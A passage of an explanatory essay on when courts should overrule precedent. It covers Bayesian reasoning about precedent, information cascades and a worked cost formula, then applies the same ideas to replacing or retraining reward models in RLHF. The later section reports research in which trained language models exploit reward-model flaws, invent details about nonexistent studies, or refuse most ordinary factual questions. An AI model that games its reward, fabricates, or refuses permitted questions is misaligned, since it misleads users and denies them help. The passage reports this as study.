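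This benefit disappears once the court's own costs are counted. When investigating costs 12, the total expected cost, including the court's work, is 12 with a bound court and 11.8 with a free one. A court that bore all these costs would always prefer to be free. Binding precedent helps because judges bear the cost of investigating while the public gets most of the benefit, so they would otherwise investigate too little. If taxpayers bear much of that cost, the case for binding precedent is weaker.

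Binding precedent gives judges a reason to work harder only if they care about what happens after they rule. If a different judge hears each case and thinks only about that case, precedent merely preserves mistakes. If judges have different values, an early judge may slant a ruling to constrain later ones. The model also assumes the right answer never changes, so it leaves out the harm of keeping a rule after society has changed.

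Chen and Eraslan suggest that their result fits the fact that higher courts' rulings, which tend to matter more, are also more binding. It fits the U.S. Supreme Court's treatment of its own precedents less well, because the Court is most willing to overrule in constitutional cases, where its errors can do the most damage. And since the Court can overrule itself, its justices have less reason to be careful than the bound court in the model. The Court requires a special justification to overrule, which puts it somewhere between Chen and Eraslan's two extremes.

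Some evidence suggests that courts become more rigid as precedents accumulate. *When Common Law Ages* (2024) examines citations in nearly four million American judicial opinions from 1800 to 2000 and finds a growing reliance on precedent. But it attributes this partly to political polarization among judges, and citations do not measure how thoroughly a judge investigated a question before deciding it.

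### How far a precedent should move a judge

A judge who accepts a precedent still has to work out what it implies for questions it did not settle. In *The Holistic Theory of Precedent*, Capps (2026) proposes that judges reason as if the precedent were correct and adjust their other beliefs to fit. They would do this through Bayesian updating, a standard method for revising probabilities given new information.

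Capps imagines a trial judge in 1971 hearing a lawsuit under the Third Amendment, which restricts the housing of soldiers in private homes. The amendment does not mention lawsuits, and the judge doubts it allows them. The Supreme Court is about to decide *Bivens*, which raises the same question about the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches. The judge doubts the Fourth allows lawsuits either, but thinks that if one amendment does, the other probably does too. The Court then rules that people can sue under the Fourth.

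| Amendments that allow lawsuits | Judge's probability before *Bivens* | After treating *Bivens* as certainly right | After treating it as probably right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth and Third | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Fourth only | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Third only | 0.05 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Neither | 0.80 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Total for the Third | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.41 |

To treat *Bivens* as certainly right, the judge rules out the two possibilities that contradict it and scales up the other two, keeping their ratio of two to one. The probability that the Third Amendment allows lawsuits rises from 15% to 67%, so the judge should let the case go ahead, even though the judge thought *Bivens* only 15% likely to be right.

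The last column shows a weaker version that Capps considers but does not adopt. In it, the judge raises the probability of the *Bivens* ruling only to 50% plus half of its original 15%, or 57.5%. The figure for the Third Amendment then reaches 41%, so the judge should dismiss the case.

Further precedents can move the judge's estimate back. In 2022, the Court refused to allow a certain kind of lawsuit under the First Amendment. In Capps's example, a judge who accepts both rulings ends up thinking there is a 20% chance that the Third Amendment allows such a lawsuit.

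The size of the shift depends on how the judge thinks the questions are connected. Another judge might be just as doubtful about *Bivens* but think the Fourth Amendment is special, and so assign 0.02 to the first row of the table and 0.13 to the second. For that judge, accepting *Bivens* would raise the figure for the Third Amendment only from 7% to 13%. Capps thinks this helps explain why judges with different outlooks can disagree in good faith about how far a precedent reaches.

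Reasoning as if a precedent were right is different from believing it. A supreme court deciding whether to overrule needs to know how likely the precedent is to be wrong, and Capps's theory does not cover that decision. But the judge can still use the same arithmetic by treating the old ruling as ordinary evidence. Suppose the judge initially puts the chance that the *Bivens* rule is right at 15%, and believes that courts answer such questions correctly 70% of the time. The odds of 15 to 85 become 35 to 85, which is a probability of 29%. The judge should be less confident than before but should still think the precedent is probably wrong. If courts were right 90% of the time, the probability would be 61%, and the judge should think the precedent is probably right.

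Nobody knows how accurate courts are on questions like this, so the calculation mostly shows what a judge would have to believe. A ruling deserves more weight if the earlier court investigated thoroughly, as Chen and Eraslan expect a court to do when its ruling will last. It deserves less if the judge has already read the earlier opinion and found its arguments weak, because those arguments are much of the ruling's value as evidence.

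### How one wrong ruling spreads

Agreement among several courts can be weak evidence when later courts follow earlier rulings over their own views. Suppose appeals courts consider a new statute one after another. Each court's own view of the statute is right 70% of the time, and nothing else favors either answer. The first two courts both think the statute valid and uphold it. The third thinks it invalid, but its one view cannot outweigh two earlier rulings, so it upholds the statute as well. Every later court is in the same position and upholds the statute whatever its own view. Six independent rulings in favor would make the statute more than 99% likely to be valid, but these six reflect only two independent views, which make it 84% likely.

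Economists call this an information cascade. Daughety and Reinganum (1999), in *Stampede to Judgment*, give the example of a federal law that six appeals courts had found constitutional before the Supreme Court struck down one of its basic provisions. They warn that such errors can last, because the Supreme Court seldom reviews a question on which the lower courts agree. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) reports the legal scholar Eric Talley's objection that cascades need very restrictive conditions, partly because judges explain their rulings in writing. A later court that reads these explanations can see how much independent thought went into a ruling.

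Courts sometimes accept a factual claim without checking the evidence for it. In *McKune v. Lile* (2002), a case about a prison therapy program, Justice Kennedy wrote that the rate at which untreated sex offenders commit new crimes "has been estimated to be as high as 80%" and called the risk "frightening and high." Ellman and Ellman (2015), in *Frightening and High*, traced the figure to Kennedy's source, a 1988 manual for people who treat offenders in prison. The manual's only source was a 1986 article in the popular magazine *Psychology Today*, written by a counselor who ran a prison treatment program, and the article gave no evidence for the number.

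A year later, in *Smith v. Doe*, the Supreme Court repeated Kennedy's phrase when it upheld Alaska's public register of sex offenders. Ellman and Ellman found the phrase in 91 judicial opinions and in briefs from 101 cases. Iowa's highest court used it to uphold limits on where offenders may live. The court wrote that "numerous authorities" had acknowledged the risk, but it cited only *Smith*. The Kansas Supreme Court relied on the phrase to uphold lifetime supervision of a man whom a state psychologist had rated a low risk.

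A 2017 column in the New York Times concluded that the true rate is far below 80%. It also reported that a federal appeals court had questioned the claim in 2016, about 14 years after *McKune*. By then many other decisions relied on the claim. Some might have come out the same way with an accurate figure, since a lower risk could still justify some restrictions, but someone would have to reexamine each one to find out.

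That is one reason an error becomes harder to remove as it spreads. *A Machine Learning Theory Perspective on Strategic Litigation* (2025) illustrates another by treating precedents as points on a chart, each with a label such as "allowed" or "banned." In this model, a high court that has changed its mind discards the fewest old rulings needed for a consistent rule to fit the rest.

Suppose a court once allowed a 24-month non-compete clause but now thinks the limit should be 12 months, and it wants to ban an 18-month clause. No single limit allows 24 months and forbids 18, so the court must overrule the old ruling. If later courts have followed that ruling by allowing clauses of 20 and 22 months, the court must overrule three rulings instead of one. If they have also allowed a 15-month clause, that ruling stays even though the court thinks it is wrong, because a 16-month limit would allow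 that clause and still ban the 18-month one.

People may have planned around each of the discarded rulings. A court can limit the disruption by leaving old judgments in place, as the Supreme Court did with decisions based on *Chevron*, but any mistakes in those judgments then remain. A widespread error is more disruptive to correct, but it still isn't worth keeping, because it also does harm in more cases. Courts therefore have a reason to correct errors early, as the House of Lords did in *R v Shivpuri* when it reversed itself after a year.

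### Do courts escalate their commitment to mistakes?

People often continue with a failing project because they have already put so much into it. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment. Gely (1998), in *Of Sinking and Escalating*, argues that stare decisis can work the same way. He begins with an executive whose company planned to build a nuclear power plant for $70 million and has spent more than $2.5 billion without finishing it. That money is a sunk cost, which nobody can recover, so it should not affect the decision to continue, but in practice it often does.

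Gely finds the same elements in case law. A court makes a decision, then hears from legislators and other courts that it may have been a mistake. The court must choose whether to stand by the decision without being sure it was wrong. Judges may hesitate to change course because they want to protect the court's reputation and appear consistent, or out of inertia. Gely concludes that courts should follow precedent less strictly and drop the traditional distinction between constitutional and statutory cases.

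The evidence for escalation comes mainly from research on management and psychology. Gely draws on studies of the Shoreham nuclear plant in New York, the Expo 86 world's fair and professional basketball teams' use of the players they drafted. These studies make it plausible that judges behave similarly, but they are not evidence about judges. Courts also differ from companies. Gely accepts that judges have a special role in making the legal system legitimate and that consistency helps them perform it, so he would weaken stare decisis rather than abolish it. New judges also replace old ones, and they have less personal stake in defending decisions they had no part in. Even judges who did take part sometimes change their minds, as Lord Bridge did in *Shivpuri*.

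A court can also have good reasons for behavior that looks like escalation. The court in Baker and Mezzetti's model keeps a rule it knows to be imperfect because improving it would take too much effort. Only effort and money that can't be recovered are irrelevant to the choice. Judges can't recover the effort they put into 40 decisions under a bad doctrine, but they should count the work of reconsidering those decisions. A company can't recover what it spent on a factory because of a precedent, but it would suffer a new loss if overruling made the factory useless. To show that courts escalate, researchers would need to compare precedents that are equally harmful and equally disruptive to overrule, and find that judges are more likely to keep the ones that took more work to build.

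## A cost comparison for overruling, worked with numbers

Judges who set aside the effort already spent on a doctrine still have to compare the harm it will do in future with the harm of changing it. Economists and legal scholars have described most parts of that comparison separately. The rule below puts them together as an illustration. No court uses it, and the numbers are invented. A court should overrule when

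(p − p′) × L ÷ (r + h) > R + D + S

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the old rule is wrong | 0.8 |
| p′ | Chance that the new rule is wrong | 0.3 |
| L | Loss each year from a wrong rule | 10 |
| r | Discount rate, or how much less a loss counts for each year it lies ahead | 0.05 |
| h | Chance each year that someone else, usually a legislature, corrects the error | 0.05 |
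| R | Reliance loss | 25 |
| D | Decision cost | 5 |
| S | Lost confidence in other rules | 10 |

The old rule has an 80% chance of costing society 10 a year, so its expected cost is 8 a year. The new rule's expected cost is 3 a year, so switching saves 5. Later savings count for less, partly because the court discounts the future by 5% a year and partly because a legislature might have corrected the error anyway. Together these work like a discount rate of 10%, and at that rate saving 5 a year forever is worth 50 today. Overruling costs 40, which is 10 less than the savings are worth, so the court should overrule.

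The quality of the replacement matters as much as the quality of the precedent. If the new rule had a 50% chance of being wrong, the gain would be only 30, and the court should keep the old rule even though it thinks that rule is 80% likely to be wrong. Justice Sotomayor complained in *Slaughter* that the majority had examined the workability of the old rule but not of its replacement, which in effect meant that it had left out p′. The old rule's chance of being wrong and the new rule's need not add up to one, because both rules may be harmful or both may be acceptable.

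### Statutes, constitutions and the chance of correction

Suppose the legislature is much more active, so h is 0.20 instead of 0.05. The gain from overruling falls from 50 to 20, and the court should now keep the precedent. The rule is just as likely to be wrong and does just as much harm each year, but overruling it would prevent only a few years of that harm.

| Yearly chance of correction (h) | Average wait for a correction | Gain from overruling | Gain minus costs of 40 |
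|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 83 | 43 |
| 5% | 20 years | 50 | 10 |
| 7.5% | 13 years | 40 | 0 |
| 20% | 5 years | 20 | −20 |

The usual argument for treating statutory precedents as stronger than constitutional ones is that Congress can correct a misread statute by passing another, while a constitutional amendment normally needs two-thirds of both houses and three-quarters of the states. Justice Brandeis wrote in 1932 that settling a rule usually matters more than settling it correctly, even when the error is serious, "provided correction can be had by legislation." Justice Kavanaugh has since emphasized that condition when quoting the passage, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Justices Spar Over Precedent*.

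Coan (2025), in *Relative Stare Decisis*, calls this the error-costs rationale and tries to give it a stronger basis. Every member of the Court had endorsed the distinction in some form by July 2025, but Coan thinks the justices misuse it by citing the general difference between the two categories as a reason to keep or discard a particular precedent. In a 2025 blog post with the same title, Coan compares this to estimating the height of Muggsy Bogues, a 5-foot-3 professional basketball player, from the fact that basketball players are taller on average than baseball players. An average h for statutes supports making statutory precedents harder to overrule on the whole, but a court deciding one case needs the h for the rule in that case.

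The two categories overlap. *Khan* concerned an antitrust statute that Congress had left the courts to develop, so nobody else was likely to correct a mistake. *Quill*, the 1992 decision on mail-order sales, interpreted the Constitution, but Congress could have used its power over interstate commerce to let states collect the tax by passing an ordinary law. In his *Wayfair* dissent, Chief Justice Roberts gave that as a reason for keeping the rule. A court that looked only at the category would get h backwards in both cases.

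Constitutional rulings also differ in whether they permit or forbid something. *Humphrey's Executor* permitted Congress to protect commissioners from dismissal, so Congress could have removed the protection from any agency by statute. *Slaughter* forbids such protection, so correcting it, if it is wrong, would take an amendment or another overruling. The two rules therefore need separate values of h. Suppose h is 5% for the old rule, as before, but only 1% for the new one. The old rule's expected loss is 8 ÷ 0.10, or 80, and the new rule's is 3 ÷ 0.06, or 50. The gain is then 30, which is less than the costs of 40. A defender of *Slaughter* could reply that the old rule's h was also close to zero, because Congress did not want to give up influence it had gained.

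If the court leaves a correction to Congress and Congress changes the rule five years later, many people will lose their plans then. The formula leaves out this later loss and counts all of R against overruling. Congress can reduce the loss by sparing existing contracts or paying compensation, which courts find harder to do, but the difference in loss between overruling and waiting for Congress is still smaller than R. In the example with an active legislature, allowing for this would make the case for keeping the precedent weaker than the figure of −20 suggests.

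Kozel (2019), in *Statutory Interpretation, Administrative Deference, and the Law of Stare Decisis*, would drop the distinction between statutory and constitutional precedent. He argues that precedent serves the same purpose for both, which is to connect judges over time so that the law stays stable as individual justices come and go. The Court's own explanations often support him. In *Patterson v. McLean Credit Union* (1989), the justices kept a 13-year-old reading of a civil rights statute and said that stare decisis has special force for statutes. But most of their reasons for following precedent, such as preventing erratic changes in the law, would apply to any precedent. Kozel also cites research that casts doubt on whether the distinction explains much about which precedents the Court has overruled in recent years.

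His argument is a good reason to give S the same weight in both kinds of case, but h still matters. Two precedents can contribute equally to the continuity of the law even if one error would last five years and the other a century. Kozel's evidence about the Court's behavior is also compatible with Coan's view, because a distinction may well predict judges' decisions poorly if they apply it by category and ignore the variation within each category.

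### What a precedent's survival shows

Coan's other argument concerns p. Congress has had the chance to override every statutory precedent, so those that survive presumably reflect more accumulated wisdom than constitutional precedents, which few people could have changed. A statutory precedent's survival then adds to whatever evidence the original ruling provides that the rule is right.

How much evidence a rule's survival provides depends on what legislators do with both good and bad rules. Suppose a court that knew nothing about a precedent's later history would think it 80% likely to be wrong. The court then learns that the rule has survived for 20 years.

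| Yearly chance that Congress overrides a wrong rule | Yearly chance that it overrides a right rule | Chance that the rule is wrong after 20 years' survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 77% |
| 5% | 0% | 59% |
| 20% | 0% | 4% |
| 5% | 4% | 76% |

In the second row, a wrong rule would have had about a 36% chance of lasting this long, and a right rule would certainly have lasted. That lowers p from 0.8 to 0.59. If nothing else changes, the gain from overruling drops from 50 to 29, and the court should keep a precedent it would otherwise have discarded. With a very active legislature, 20 years of survival almost proves that the rule is right. A judge who already considered the rule's long survival when settling on 80% should not reduce that figure again, because that would count the same evidence twice.

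The last row shows how the argument can fail. If Congress overrides good rules nearly as often as bad ones, perhaps because it responds to whichever industry lobbies hardest, a rule's survival is very little evidence that it is good. *Let Congress Do It*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, argues for never overruling statutory precedents, but it rejects as unrealistic the idea that Congress approves of every decision it fails to reverse. A bill can fail because nobody had time for it, or because a committee blocked it for unrelated reasons.

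This objection weakens Coan's epistemic argument more than the error-costs argument, though it applies to both. A Congress that seldom acts has a low h, so its silence is weak evidence, and the chance that it will help gives the court little reason to hold back. Both arguments are therefore strongest in areas of law that legislators watch closely and amend often. Tax law may qualify, but an obscure clause that affects a few hundred people probably does not.

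The court's own policy may also change h. If the justices never overruled statutory precedents, people hurt by a bad one would take their complaints to Congress instead of hiring lawyers for another test case, and Congress might respond more often. We would need evidence to know whether it would respond often enough to justify a flat rule, and the answer is probably different for a well-organized trade association than for scattered prisoners or tenants.

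### When waiting is worth more than acting

In the original example, overruling is worth 10 more than keeping the precedent forever. But the court may also be able to wait. Suppose that after a year it would know whether the old rule is wrong, but would have learned nothing new about the replacement.

| What the court would learn | Chance | Value of overruling now | Value of waiting, then choosing |
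|---|---|---|---|
| The old rule is wrong | 80% | 70 − 40 = 30 | 30 |
| The old rule is right | 20% | −30 − 40 = −70 | 0 |
| Average | | 10 | 24 |

If the old rule is wrong, replacing it saves an average of 7 a year, worth 70. If it is right, replacing it costs 40, and the 30% chance that the new rule does harm adds an expected loss of 30. A court that waits avoids these losses by keeping the precedent if it turns out to be right. The average gain from waiting is 24, but it arrives a year late, so at 10% it is worth about 22 today. Waiting is therefore worth more than twice as much as acting at once, even though acting at once passes the test.

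Waiting is valuable because a court that overrules too soon would leave its mistake in place. Changing back would cost another 40 and avoid an expected loss of only 30.

If learning that the old rule is wrong also made the new one look better, as it would when only one of several rival answers can be right, waiting would be worth up to about 34. But with the other numbers unchanged, the court should act at once if it is already more than about 96% sure that the precedent is wrong, or if the year's evidence would point the right way less than about two-thirds of the time. Waiting also loses its advantage if people keep building on the old rule in the meantime and the delay adds more than about 16 to the cost of changing it. *Shivpuri* was a case of this last kind, because lower courts would have gone on applying the mistaken rule to new defendants.

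Economists have studied the same problem for legislatures, treating a new law as an investment. *Optimal Legal Moments and Stabilization Rules*, by Fagan and Khan, lists four conditions under which lawmakers delay in a 2004 model by Parisi, Fon and Ghei: the cost of making the law is sunk, the legal environment is becoming more certain, the value of the rule is rising, and its immediate benefits are small. The example above meets three of them: the court cannot recover the 40 it spends, a year brings certainty, and waiting that year forgoes a saving of only 5. Kornhauser's example of drivers and pedestrians meets the condition of rising value, since strict liability became more valuable each year as walking did.

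Waiting is harder to defend for a court than for a legislature. A legislature can put a bill aside, but a court that has taken a case must decide it, and if it keeps a bad rule while it waits, that rule may injure one of the parties. The U.S. Supreme Court can avoid this by refusing to hear a case, but the delay then harms the party that lost in the lower court. Waiting also helps only if the court will learn something in the meantime. Different states may try different rules, or an expected study may show how a rule affects prices. If judges disagree about the meaning of an 18th-century text, they are unlikely to learn much by waiting another year.

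Delay has a further disadvantage in Fagan and Khan's model, which concerns laws meant to prevent a crisis. People's preparations make such a law more effective, but they prepare less when the law is far off. For example, residents will repair their houses behind a planned sea wall if they expect it soon, but not if it is many years away. The lawmaker should therefore act earlier than it would if it ignored their response, even though it gives up some chance to learn. This applies only partly to courts. A state that expects a court to overrule a precedent soon may draft a replacement statute, which would make the change easier, but a court can rarely promise when, or even whether, it will act.

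Lawmakers who don't want to wait can sometimes adopt a vaguer rule. *Real Options Theory for Law Makers* (Obidzinski and Deffains, 2006) treats vagueness as a form of flexibility and finds that waiting is worth more when the planned rule is more precise. A vague rule leaves room to adjust as circumstances change, so there is less to lose by adopting it early. *Khan* can be read as an example, because case-by-case review spared the Court from working out in 1997 exactly which price caps were harmful, though it raised the decision cost of every later case.

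### Distinguishing as a partial correction

A court can also fix part of an error. In *A model of common law adjudication*, Panjwani (2025) models what an appeals court gains from following, distinguishing or overruling a precedent. The model takes a theory that explains choices by the reasons behind them and extends it to choices made over time. Panjwani uses it to illustrate "stealth overruling," in which a court removes a precedent's effect without declaring it overruled, and to help explain why judges prefer narrow decisions.

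The cost comparison also covers this choice, though much more crudely than Panjwani's model does. Suppose the court in the original example could create an exception that achieves 2 of the possible 5 in yearly savings, at a total cost of 5. The exception is worth 20, or 15 after costs, so the court should prefer it to overruling outright, which is worth 10 after costs. But the remaining savings are then worth only 30. If overruling the rest of the rule would cost the other 35, the court will never do it, so a sensible exception can leave the rest of a bad rule in place permanently.

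Stealth overruling seems meant to capture the whole gain without incurring S. The court changes the law but tells the public that its precedents are intact. This can work only if people fail to notice, and the lawyers who advise businesses and governments generally do notice. Lower courts have to guess how much of the old rule is left, which raises D. The justices' dispute in *Callais* shows that judges may also disagree about whether a stealth overruling has occurred.

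### Numbers that nobody has

Researchers can estimate some of these quantities. Lawyers' bills and court time give a rough figure for D, and a company's accounts show some of R, such as what it spent on a warehouse. Researchers can also count how often Congress overrides the Court's readings of statutes, but that gives an average h for a group of precedents, and Coan warns against using that kind of figure in a single case. The discount rate, r, is partly a moral choice about how much future people's losses count. Lowering r from 5% to 1% raises the gain in the original example from 50 to 83.

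The values p and p′ are judges' degrees of belief, which nobody can measure. Capps stresses that the Bayesian method he uses describes ideal reasoning, not how people actually reason. No human being can hold precise probabilities that are consistent across every legal question. Yet a small difference in p can change the answer. At costs of 40, the court should overrule if p is 0.75 and keep the precedent if p is 0.65, and few judges could say with confidence which figure described their own view.

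S is just as hard to estimate. In *Casey*, the three justices who wrote the controlling opinion argued that the Court's power rests on legitimacy earned over time, and that the whole country would suffer if that legitimacy were undermined. They offered no way to measure how much of it one overruling would take away. S could even be negative, if keeping a notorious mistake damages public confidence more than correcting it. Reliance, R, is similarly hard to measure in extreme cases. *When Should the Supreme Court Follow its Own Mistaken Precedents?*, a post on the Volokh Conspiracy blog, accepts that the country may have to live with the 19th-century rulings that upheld paper money, despite a strong argument that they were mistaken. It adds that most commentators have no general account of how strong reliance must be to save a wrong precedent. In the original example, the formula requires R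 to exceed 35, but a judge would still have to put a figure on R.

Judges disagree most deeply about L. In a commercial case, they can picture the loss as higher prices or abandoned projects. In a constitutional case, its size depends on what they think the Constitution is for. Lash argues that this explains why the justices seem to apply stare decisis inconsistently. The *Casey* opinion held that even if *Roe* was wrong, the mistake concerned only the strength of the state's interest in protecting the fetus, not the woman's liberty, which would make L modest. A judge who thought *Roe* had taken a grave moral question away from voters without authority would put L far higher. With the other numbers as before, the threshold is an L of 8. A judge who puts L at 5 sees a gain of 25 and keeps the precedent, while a colleague who puts it at 20 sees a gain of 100 and overrules it, though they agree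 about everything else.

Lash accepts this and thinks some errors are so costly that stare decisis should not apply to them. Justice Thomas's test in *Gamble* goes further. It in effect requires a p close to one and ignores every cost on the right-hand side. That also makes h irrelevant, and Law & Liberty's *Why Justice Thomas Is Wrong about Precedent* points out that his rule covers both statutory and constitutional cases.

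His approach does avoid an awkwardness that Hoyer (2026) identifies for formalists, who want judges to apply rules and not weigh competing interests. Following precedent is a neutral rule, but the Court's criteria for abandoning it closely resemble the balancing tests that formalists usually reject. Writing those criteria as a formula shows where a judge's own values enter, mainly through L and S, but doesn't remove the need for them.

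Kozel's book *Settled Versus Right* (2017) proposes a different solution. Lain, in *Mostly Settled, but Right for Now*, describes it as an attempt to separate deference to precedent from the interpretive methods that produced the precedent and often determine how much deference it gets. Justices with opposed theories of the Constitution might then agree about when to overrule, because they would leave their theories out of the decision. In the formula, individual judges would no longer set L. The drawback is that a court would treat a trivial error and a terrible one in much the same way. Kozel therefore makes an exception for extreme cases, as Capps notes, but judges who disagree about L will also disagree about which cases are extreme.

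## Replacing or retraining a reward model

A wrong legal rule may do about the same harm every year, but a flawed reward model does more harm the longer a developer trains a language model against it. Training makes high-scoring answers more common, and some answers score highly only because of flaws in the reward model. People look for loopholes in legal rules too, but less thoroughly, since a single training run can try hundreds of thousands of answers on the same reward model.

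### How training finds a reward model's mistakes

A reward model learns from labels on answers that an earlier version of the language model wrote. When the language model starts training against it, new answers resemble the labeled ones and the scores are fairly reliable. As training changes the answers, the reward model scores kinds of writing that no labeler judged. It overrates some of them, and training makes those more common. The score then keeps rising while true quality levels off or falls, which researchers call reward model over-optimization.

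Selecting for high scores also selects for errors that inflate them. Suppose that quality and the reward model's errors both follow a normal curve, vary by the same amount and are unrelated. If an answer scores 2 points above average, we should expect 1 point to come from quality and 1 from error. Quality still rises in this example, but half as fast as the score. Quality can fall if the reward model makes its largest errors on unusual answers, because training makes those answers common.

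The best-known early measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They let a large reward model stand in for human labelers, treated its scores as the truth, and trained smaller reward models on its labels. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far a language model's output probabilities have moved from where they started. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the curve

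gain in true quality = d × (α − β log d)

and for best-of-n sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged and picks the highest-scoring of n answers, they fitted

gain in true quality = d × (α − βd).

Each method has its own α, which sets how fast quality rises at first, and its own β, which sets how fast errors reduce it. With invented values of 1 and 0.3 in the reinforcement learning curve, quality peaks at a d of about 10, roughly 3.1 points above its starting level, and returns to that level at a d of about 28. Lowering β to 0.2 moves the peak to a d of about 55 and raises it to about 11 points. More labels and larger reward models both reduce over-optimization, according to the same research. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, concludes that developers need fresh human judgments and safety tests in addition to a high score.

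More recent work estimates how much of a rising score is real. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained language models with 1 to 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) against reward models of similar size. They used the average of two larger reward models as the measure of true quality, put all scores on a common scale, and calculated

unearned share = 1 − (gain in true quality ÷ gain in score).

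In one run, this share was 7% after 50 training steps and 39% after 600. True quality peaked at step 370, so almost none of the later gain in score reflected better quality. Across four pairings of language model and reward model, the final share ranged from 41% to 66%. Quality leveled off but did not collapse. Wang, Du and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, a deduction from the reward that grows as the language model moves away from its starting point.

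Two of their reward models each ranked about 80% of unfamiliar pairs correctly, so comparing accuracy alone would not have shown a developer that they encouraged opposite faults. Language models trained with the first learned to invent details. When asked about studies, laws and companies that do not exist, they made something up 97% to 100% of the time, compared with 83% to 95% before this training. Language models trained with the second learned to avoid answering. The share of ordinary factual questions left unanswered rose from 10% to 67% for one language model and from 21% to 98% for the other.

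### Four rounds of retraining

A developer can collect labels on the language model's current answers, retrain the reward model on them, train the language model again, and repeat. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested several ways of doing this with AlpacaFarm, a public collection of 52,000 instructions for such experiments. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the labels in place of humans. The language model had 410 million parameters, and the reward models under test had 70 million or 160 million.

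In each round, the current language model wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the large model labeled which was better. A new reward model learned from the labels, and the language model then trained against it for 6,000 steps. Every 300 steps, the large model scored answers to 2,000 instructions not used in training. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds and repeated almost every version eight times with different random seeds.

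| Choice | Options | Result by the fourth round |
|---|---|---|
| Which labels to train on | Newest only; all rounds together; a fixed-size sample from all rounds | All rounds together did best |
| Which reward function to use | Newest reward model; average score of all of them; lowest score from any of them; one model with averaged parameters | Little difference with small reward models |
| Where to restart the language model | Original model; latest model; a blend of earlier models | The original was the most reliable |

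When every round restarted from the original language model, all three ways of handling the labels beat a single round. In the first round, true quality collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200, and the average score fell below zero. By the fourth round, the average score stayed positive even at those divergences. Training on all the labels together worked best, most clearly at divergences between 50 and 200, but the compute needed to train the reward model grew with every round. Sampling from all rounds kept that compute constant but did only slightly better than using the newest labels alone.

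Combining several reward models was meant to give the same benefit without retraining on all the labels. At 70 million parameters, it did not perform significantly better than the newest reward model alone. At 160 million, taking the average or lowest score improved results substantially and came close to the version that used all the labels. Both methods require the developer to run every past reward model during training.

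The starting point for each round determined whether the language model could recover from an early mistake. When each round continued from the latest language model, quality collapsed again in the second round, and the average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. The same labeling method had worked well with a restart each round. Wolf and colleagues blame the long training, which had reduced the variety of the model's answers. Even an excellent reward model can't reinforce good answers that the language model has stopped writing. Blending improved results steadily on average, but it did not rescue the worst runs and never matched restarting.

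Most methods gained little after the third round. The first reward model had learned only from the original model's answers, so the second had many unfamiliar kinds of answers to learn. Each later reward model started with fewer errors for training to exploit. Restarting the language model also limits the gains, because it discards earlier progress. Some over-optimization remained after four rounds under every option, and in each round the reward model's scores diverged again from the large model's after enough training.

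Ideally, repeated retraining would reach a point where the reward model stops changing. Mathematicians have proved that this happens quickly under certain conditions. One is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the answers. Reinforcement learning generally does not meet this condition, so Wolf and colleagues could not rely on the proof.

The best version kept every old label and discarded the trained language model. A court doing the same would keep all its precedents, add rulings on new kinds of cases, and undo what people had built in the meantime. But the large model's standard never changed during the experiment, so the old labels were never out of date. If the labels had followed a mistaken guideline, keeping them would have passed the mistake on to every new reward model. The experiment therefore supports extending a sound standard to new cases, but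 it does not test whether to keep a bad one. The models were also very small, even by 2025 standards.

### How often to refresh

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind compared schedules for training a language model and its reward model. The language model had 9 billion parameters, and a separate reward model, built on a much larger language model, simulated human choices. A developer can collect all the labels first and train once, retrain after every 25,600 choices, or adjust both models after every 64. Periodic retraining restarts both models from their original state and uses all the labels gathered so far, the combination that worked best for Wolf and colleagues. Shorter periods give better results, but the developer has to train new models more often, which eventually takes too much computation to be practical.

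Continuous adjustment avoids that problem because it never starts over. Combined with a method for choosing the most informative pairs of answers to label, it needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match one-off training with 200,000. Part of that gain comes from choosing better pairs rather than from updating more often. But earlier algorithms for continuous training improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive amount to every reward signal.

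The reward model itself can also collapse if it is updated badly. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, an April 2026 paper on mathematical reasoning, the simplest form of continuous updating quickly drove the reward model's accuracy down toward chance, and the language model ended up worse than with a reward model that never changed. Balancing the updates fixed this. Frequent updates can evidently work. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a system that updates its reward model at every step, before scoring new answers, so that the scores fit what the language model is currently writing.

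A developer can also forecast what a new reward model will do. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, sample about 16 answers to each prompt from the current language model and score them with the old and new reward models. If answers with headings gain more from the switch than other answers to the same prompt, training will produce more headings. In symbols,

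change in a feature ≈ κ × average covariance of (the feature, new score − old score),

where κ depends on how long and how fast the developer trains. They recorded their forecasts before running the training. For artificial edits to a reward model, they correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which the forecast was consistent, and explained 82% of the variation in size. For three real upgrades, to reward models trained on more data or built on a different base model, they explained 66%. True quality rose early in training under all three.

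They also tested whether a short trial run could replace a full one. For the real upgrades, the ranking after 30 steps still held after 200, but for the artificial edits it reversed, so a developer who stopped at step 30 would have chosen badly. The early ranking failed, and the language model changed most, after edits that cut the reward for a very common feature such as headings.

A developer may also keep the reward model and check it. Wang, Du and colleagues replaced some of its scores with the true measure and penalized answers it had overrated. When they checked 20% of answers and applied mild penalties, AI judges preferred the resulting model's answers to the original model's 71.4% of the time. When they checked 2% and made the penalties ten times as heavy, the rate was 67.2%, hardly better than the 66.6% without any checks.

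### Scores, thresholds and negative flips

A reward model's scores have no natural zero because only the gaps between them matter, so two equally good reward models could give the same answer a 2 and a 7. A developer who has been discarding every answer that scores below 4 therefore can't keep using that threshold once the reward model changes.

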